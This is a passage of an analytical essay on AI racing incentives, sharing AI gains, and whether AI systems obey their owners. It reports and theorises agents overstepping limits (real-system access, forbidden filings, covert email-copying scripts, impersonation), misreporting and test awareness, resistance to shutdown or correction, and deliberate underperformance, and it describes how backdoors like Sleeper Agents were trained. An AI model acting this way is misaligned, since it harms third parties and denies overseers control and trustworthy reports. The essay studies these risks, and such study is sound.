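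The players still have a reason to race if the second player gets 60 instead of nothing, because going second is then worth −48, which is still worse than −25. The harm still cancels out of the comparison because it doesn't depend on who goes first. A prize for second place reduces the pressure to race, but it has to be nearly as good as the first prize to remove that pressure.

The result depends more heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In the example, if both players waited a year and used the time to cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 5%, going first would be worth 75 instead of −25, and going second would improve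 from −90 to −15. The size of the harm matters again once waiting can reduce the risk. Tan replies that the players no longer have this choice once the race is under way.

Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence for Tan's model. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, which a player in Tan's model would have no reason to do. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow the general pace of progress only if the whole industry did, which is close to what Tan predicts. The delay may also have barely weakened Anthropic's position, in which case it isn't a good test of Tan's model.

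### Proposals to share the gains

Tan suggests making the winner share its gains. In the example, if the winner had to give 47 of its 100 to the other player, going first would be worth about −58 and going second about −57, so neither would want to be first. He also considers making developers legally liable for a catastrophe, and calculates that the penalty would have to equal the combined harm to both players, 2*D*. Nobody could collect damages after a global disaster, but Tan answers that the threat of liability could still deter a company beforehand. However, that threat may have little effect on a company that already stands to lose everything.

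The best-known plan for sharing the gains is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues. An AI company would make a binding promise, before it had any extreme profits, to give away part of them if they ever came. The amount would depend on how large its profits were relative to world output. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. The plan's main attraction is that signing costs a company little today.

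The schedule would raise very little at present. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is about $261 billion, and it would owe about $1.4 billion of that. Anthropic would owe nothing. No leading laboratory appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. That history supports the main objection to the clause, that a company can renegotiate its promise once large sums are at stake. A company rich enough to owe half its windfall might also be too powerful for any court to make it pay.

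Governments have tried sharing the machines themselves. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give academics access to compute, and Britain opened a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. These programmes help researchers who would otherwise have no chips, but they are tiny by the industry's standards. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million by the end of 2025, more than 300 times as many. A government that tried to close that gap would have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia at its prices, so much of the public money would end up as private profit.

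Governments could also tax the gains. Economists use the word "rent" for income beyond what is needed to keep an asset in use, such as the extra that a chip maker can charge during a shortage. In principle, a government can tax rent heavily without reducing production, because the chip maker would supply the chips even for less. In practice, it is hard to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. If investors expect the government to take the profits of every company that succeeds, they will invest less in risky companies.

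A simpler version taxes revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take around 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would have raised about $510 million. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing, because Anthropic had no operating profit that quarter. But a revenue tax takes the same share from a struggling company as from a thriving one, and companies may pass it on to users. No major economy appears to have adopted Amodei's idea.

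Judging by the accounts, a tax on laboratories alone would probably miss most of today's profits, which go to Nvidia and to shareholders. The United States can tax many of these companies and shareholders directly. A country without a leading laboratory, a chip maker or many shareholders has much less to tax, and its people benefit mainly from cheaper and better services.

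## Whether the system would act for its owner

Shares, contracts and taxes can divide the gains from Norrland's model only if the model acts for Norrland. AI companies' products have mostly acted for their owners, since customers would not otherwise pay for them. But this gets harder for a company to confirm as its models take on longer jobs with less supervision.

### Work that nobody can fully watch

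Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal gets an agent to act on its behalf, but their aims differ somewhat, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. For example, a landlord can see the wall her builder put up but not the pipes behind it. She can inspect the work as it progresses, pay by results, or choose a builder with a reputation to lose.

Norrland can inspect its model's work, but it trains the model instead of paying it, and training rewards outputs that score well. Suppose Norrland rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Writing a good program is usually the surest way to pass, but sometimes it's easier to write one that passes the tests and fails everywhere else, and training rewards that just as much. Norrland may end up with a model whose goals are close to what the company wanted but not quite the same, and nobody can reliably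 find the difference by reading the weights.

A small difference between the system's goals and its owner's may do little harm. Many firms prosper even though some employees pad their expenses. If Norrland's model wasted 3% of its effort, Norrland would still get most of the benefit. The difference becomes a problem when Norrland doesn't notice the model's faults or when the model can prevent Norrland from correcting them.

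More capable models make faults easier to miss, partly because they produce more. Suppose Norrland's reviewers can properly check 200 pieces of work a day, and one piece in 100 has a serious fault. If the model produces 1,000 pieces a day, the reviewers find about two faults and miss eight. If a better model produces 10,000 pieces a day and only one in 1,000 has a serious fault, they miss about ten. The work may also become too difficult for the reviewers to judge. Norrland could use AI reviewers, but then it would have to check those.

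Tests before release are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base decisions about release and safeguards partly on test results, while their models increasingly recognise tests. Researchers at OpenAI say this awareness appears to grow with capability and has already affected some test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of jobs, so that 500 tests turn up about ten cases. Its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary use, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in them. Norrland now finds about one case and wrongly concludes that the problem has almost gone away.

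Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can oversee the capability–control gap. There are no units for measuring either one, and they caution that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. In practice, an owner needs to know whether it can still correct the model after finding a fault.

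### Why almost any goal might be enough

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead a system to resist correction, even if it had no ambition of its own. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he presented at a conference in 2008, he identified several "drives", tendencies that advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of that presentation, is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

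The robot takes whatever actions it expects will win it the most games. Better software would help it win from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change might replace its goal, and it would then win fewer games for the rest of its existence, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. It has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't win games while it is off. More computers and energy would also help it win, no matter who owns them.

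Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more consistent over time, because they would look for their own inconsistencies and remove them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids such traps acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single measure, called a utility function. Omohundro therefore thought a self-improving system would end up with a clearly defined goal to protect.

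He allowed three exceptions to goal protection. A system might change its goals if a goal referred to its own stored copy, if a goal took up too much storage, or if visibly adding a desire for revenge would deter attackers. He considered the first two unlikely.

If Omohundro is right, even a model whose goal is very nearly the one Norrland intended would have a reason to resist the retraining that could remove the remaining difference.

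One objection is that some goals give a system little reason to do any of this. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A system that only has to translate one document by noon also gains little from taking over a data centre. But owners will pay more for systems that handle open-ended projects, and those systems fit Omohundro's assumptions better.

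A second objection is that the theorem proves less than it seems to. Almost any behaviour maximises something. A robot that always lets people turn it off, for example, could be maximising a measure that scores this highly. A consistent system will therefore resist being turned off only if it also gives more weight to results in the world than to how it gets them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, takes Omohundro to mean that for goal-seeking systems the goal always justifies the means. That needn't be true if designers can build limits on the means into the goal, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

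Others have argued that a very intelligent system would tend to behave ethically, because it would usually gain more by cooperating. For example, buying computers is less risky than stealing them when the victims can retaliate. This is a good reason to expect restraint from a system that depends on people, but it becomes weaker as the system becomes more powerful.

Given these objections, Omohundro's warning applies only to systems that plan far ahead and pursue results by any available route. Developers make a model more like these systems whenever they train it not to give up.

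### Gans's reason for an AI to hold back

The economist Joshua Gans started from the same fears but reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He argued that if people can't control an AI more powerful than themselves, an AI that builds a more powerful AI should have the same trouble, so it might decide not to build one. He developed the argument using Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

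In Gans's model economy, the strong can take everything from the weak. The paperclip AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If every gain brings in more than it costs, and the AI can gain strength by itself, it continues until it has taken everything. Gans then changes how it gains strength:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with their own targeted goals.
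2. Gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.
3. That specialist would have different interests from its maker, an appetite for more resources than its maker could safely spare, and more strength than its maker.
4. The maker understands all of this.

If switched on, the specialist would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, and the paperclip AI could then make no paperclips. It can make some by trading, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still employ research AIs, because in the model they can't take anything from it. People lose nothing, since the paperclip AI gets its resources only through voluntary exchange.

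The first premise leaves out several kinds of improvement. An AI can use more chips, run more copies of itself or rewrite its scaffold without creating anything that has a new goal. It may also be able to edit its own weights, as Qwen3.5 27B did with modest results. Gans asks whether an AI that reprograms itself becomes a different entity, and whether the old one could commit the new one to its goals. He says his paper can't answer that, and that the danger would return if an AI could make such a commitment. For now, the largest gains still come from training new models, which is the kind of improvement the premise fits best.

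The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2018. Developers now use one general model for coding, negotiation and research, so a system might become powerful without using a specialist. Research can also bring power as a by-product. If a research AI discovers how to make robots at a tenth of the cost, whoever controls the discovery becomes more powerful.

Gans gives more attention to the third premise, because the paperclip AI might give its successor the goal of serving it. He replies that the successor could never be sure its job was finished, so it would have a reason to stay on and gather a little more power in case its maker needed it, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This argument depends on the successor putting its own estimate of its maker's needs above its maker's instructions, which a better-designed successor might not do.

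An AI might also have advantages that people lack, since it could start its successor from a copy of its own weights and run thousands of trials. But today's models don't contain a written goal that they could pass on. If a model has goals, they are spread over billions of weights, and the model may be no better than its developers at finding them. Gans's premise is therefore more plausible for trained networks than for the systems with explicit goals that Omohundro described.

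The argument also depends on how sure the maker is that it would lose to its successor. Suppose trade gives the paperclip AI 1,000 paperclips a day, and a loyal successor would give it a million. If the AI cares only about the average result, the successor is worth building when the chance of loyalty is above one in 1,000. Gans's AI refuses because in his model that chance is zero. The decision could also change if another AI is about to build a powerful successor anyway, because that successor may take the paperclips even if the first AI builds nothing.

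In a real laboratory, managers decide whether to build the next model, so an AI that wanted to prevent a successor would have to refuse the work or deliberately do it badly. That might be good for everyone else, but Norrland would have paid for self-improvement and got a system that held back the improvement for its own reasons.

### Overstepping in 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After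 Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

The model's greater capability and its tendency to overstep may be connected. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up easily is less useful but rarely oversteps. OpenAI ended up with a more capable model that it couldn't sell as planned.

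OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers intend. The newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that equal scores on tests that are becoming less trustworthy mean OpenAI is losing ground. That inference is reasonable, though the scores alone can't show how much.

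On July 30, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

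The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it worked out that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and says it saw no evidence of any model pursuing a goal of its own. The company was assessing its own product, and had not yet completed a planned outside review with METR.

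*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports later cases. Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. The form is the clearest example of disobedience, though Cross's short account doesn't explain why the agents submitted it.

OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, but isn't certain. If so, a safety measure produced behaviour that nobody wanted.

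Too much obedience can also cause harm. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* describes an autumn test in which Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and posed as its employees. Trajectory Labs said they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hadn't independently confirmed this. The agents followed one instruction so persistently that they ignored limits any sensible employee would have taken for granted.

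These cases are good evidence that companies can't yet rely on their agents to stay within bounds, but much weaker evidence of what the agents were aiming at. An agent may overstep because it pursues its assigned task too hard, misunderstands its situation, or has some other aim, and a single incident can look the same whichever is true. Repeated tests could help distinguish these causes. A separate aim is unlikely if the overstepping stops when developers change the task or correct the agent's misunderstanding. It becomes much more plausible if the agent keeps working towards the same result across unrelated tasks, even when this lowers its score.

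However, Omohundro's argument doesn't require a separate aim, since people gave his robot the goal of winning at chess. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, Mythos 5 needed something that would help with its assigned task, so it tried unsuccessfully to obtain money. That is a small example of seeking resources for someone else's goal. But Anthropic reports that no model copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, so these incidents don't support Omohundro's claim about self-protection.

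### Whom an obedient model would obey

Even a perfectly obedient model needs a rule for whose orders to follow. Norrland's shareholders own the company, the board appoints the chief executive, the chief executive directs the staff, and the staff train the model. Each of these relationships has its own principal–agent problem. If the board orders the model to stop a project and the chief executive orders it to continue, the rule "obey the owner" doesn't determine which order it should follow.

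In practice, much of the control over the system belongs to people who might not be identifiable from an organisation chart. Engineers choose the training examples and decide which answers to reward. Others hold the passwords needed to change the model or run it without the usual monitoring. An employee with no shares in Norrland may therefore have much more influence over the system than a shareholder who owns a tenth of the company.

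An obedient model could also weaken shareholders' and the board's control over managers. As in an AI-enabled coup, a chief executive who wanted to deceive the board would no longer need accountants, lawyers and engineers, who might report the deception or refuse to help. Norrland's shareholders might therefore be better off with a model that refuses some of the managers' orders.

### Loyalty to one person

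Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared that AI systems with hidden loyalties could help someone stage a coup. Hidden loyalties would also threaten a company, because the other principals wouldn't know they needed protection. Ordinary tests would probably miss a model that favoured one person's interests only in rare situations, because they would have to reproduce one of those situations to detect it.

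In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) created a simple version of a hidden loyalty. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against examples of it could teach the models to hide it better. This suggests that a company might fail to remove a hidden loyalty that an insider had planted. The experiment doesn't show that models develop such loyalties on their own, because the researchers trained the behaviour in themselves.

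The older model could pass its loyalty to a successor by favouring the same person when it writes part of the successor's training data, marks its answers, or reviews the code that trains it. The loyalty might also pass on without deliberate effort. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The effect generally appeared only when the two models had started from the same original model.

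A conditional loyalty to a chief executive is much more complex than a liking for owls, so it may not pass as easily from one model to the next. But companies often build a new version from an existing model, which makes this kind of transmission possible. Training the new version from scratch would prevent it but would be very expensive, and the older model could still influence its successor by grading its answers.

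To guard against this, Norrland could require several people to approve changes to training, keep records that no single employee can alter, and have unrelated models check each other. Outside inspection would also help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire into its laboratories. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. According to the Russian business magazine Inc., Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material. Those limits matter most if the person who planted the loyalty can influence what the inspectors see.

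### Who pays for the damage

An owner can profit from a disobedient model if other people bear the cost of its mistakes. If Norrland earns $50 million from agents that do $60 million of damage to strangers, it profits despite the net loss to the world. Unless Norrland has to pay for the damage, it has little financial reason to stop using the agents.

Making companies pay is difficult when the harm could be larger than everything they own. Hanson suggested a way round this in a 2023 post, *Foom Liability*. He would make AI developers strictly liable, so that they paid for harm whether or not they had been careless, and would increase the damages when a small accident had features that might lead to a much larger one:

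$$D = (M + H)\,F^{N}$$

*D* is the amount the developer owes, *H* is the actual harm and *M* is a fixed extra sum. *N* is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as the system deceiving people, resisting its owner's control or stealing property. *F* is a number above 1 that multiplies the bill for each sign.

Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. An ordinary accident that does $200,000 of harm would cost Norrland $1.2 million. If three warning signs contributed, the same harm would cost it $9.6 million. Norrland would then have a reason to fix deceptive or uncontrollable behaviour while the accidents were still small. Courts could apply Hanson's formula to accidents like those of 2026, whereas the liability that Tan proposes would have to wait for a catastrophe.

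Eightfold damages work only if small accidents come first and have the same causes as large ones. They could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its July incidents by reviewing its own records, and the two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The law could reduce damages for companies that promptly report their own incidents and increase them for companies that hide incidents.

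On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Inc. reports that he accuses the company of breaking the state's unfair-competition law and endangering the public, and wants the court to make it change how it tests models. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces similar risks. Under strict liability, people harmed by the incidents could recover their losses without proving neglect.

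Damages would fall on Norrland's shareholders, who may have known nothing about the decision that caused the harm. If the law also required developers to carry insurance, insurers would have a financial reason to inspect the models beforehand. A model that tended to exceed its instructions would cost its owner more to insure, even in a year when nothing went wrong.
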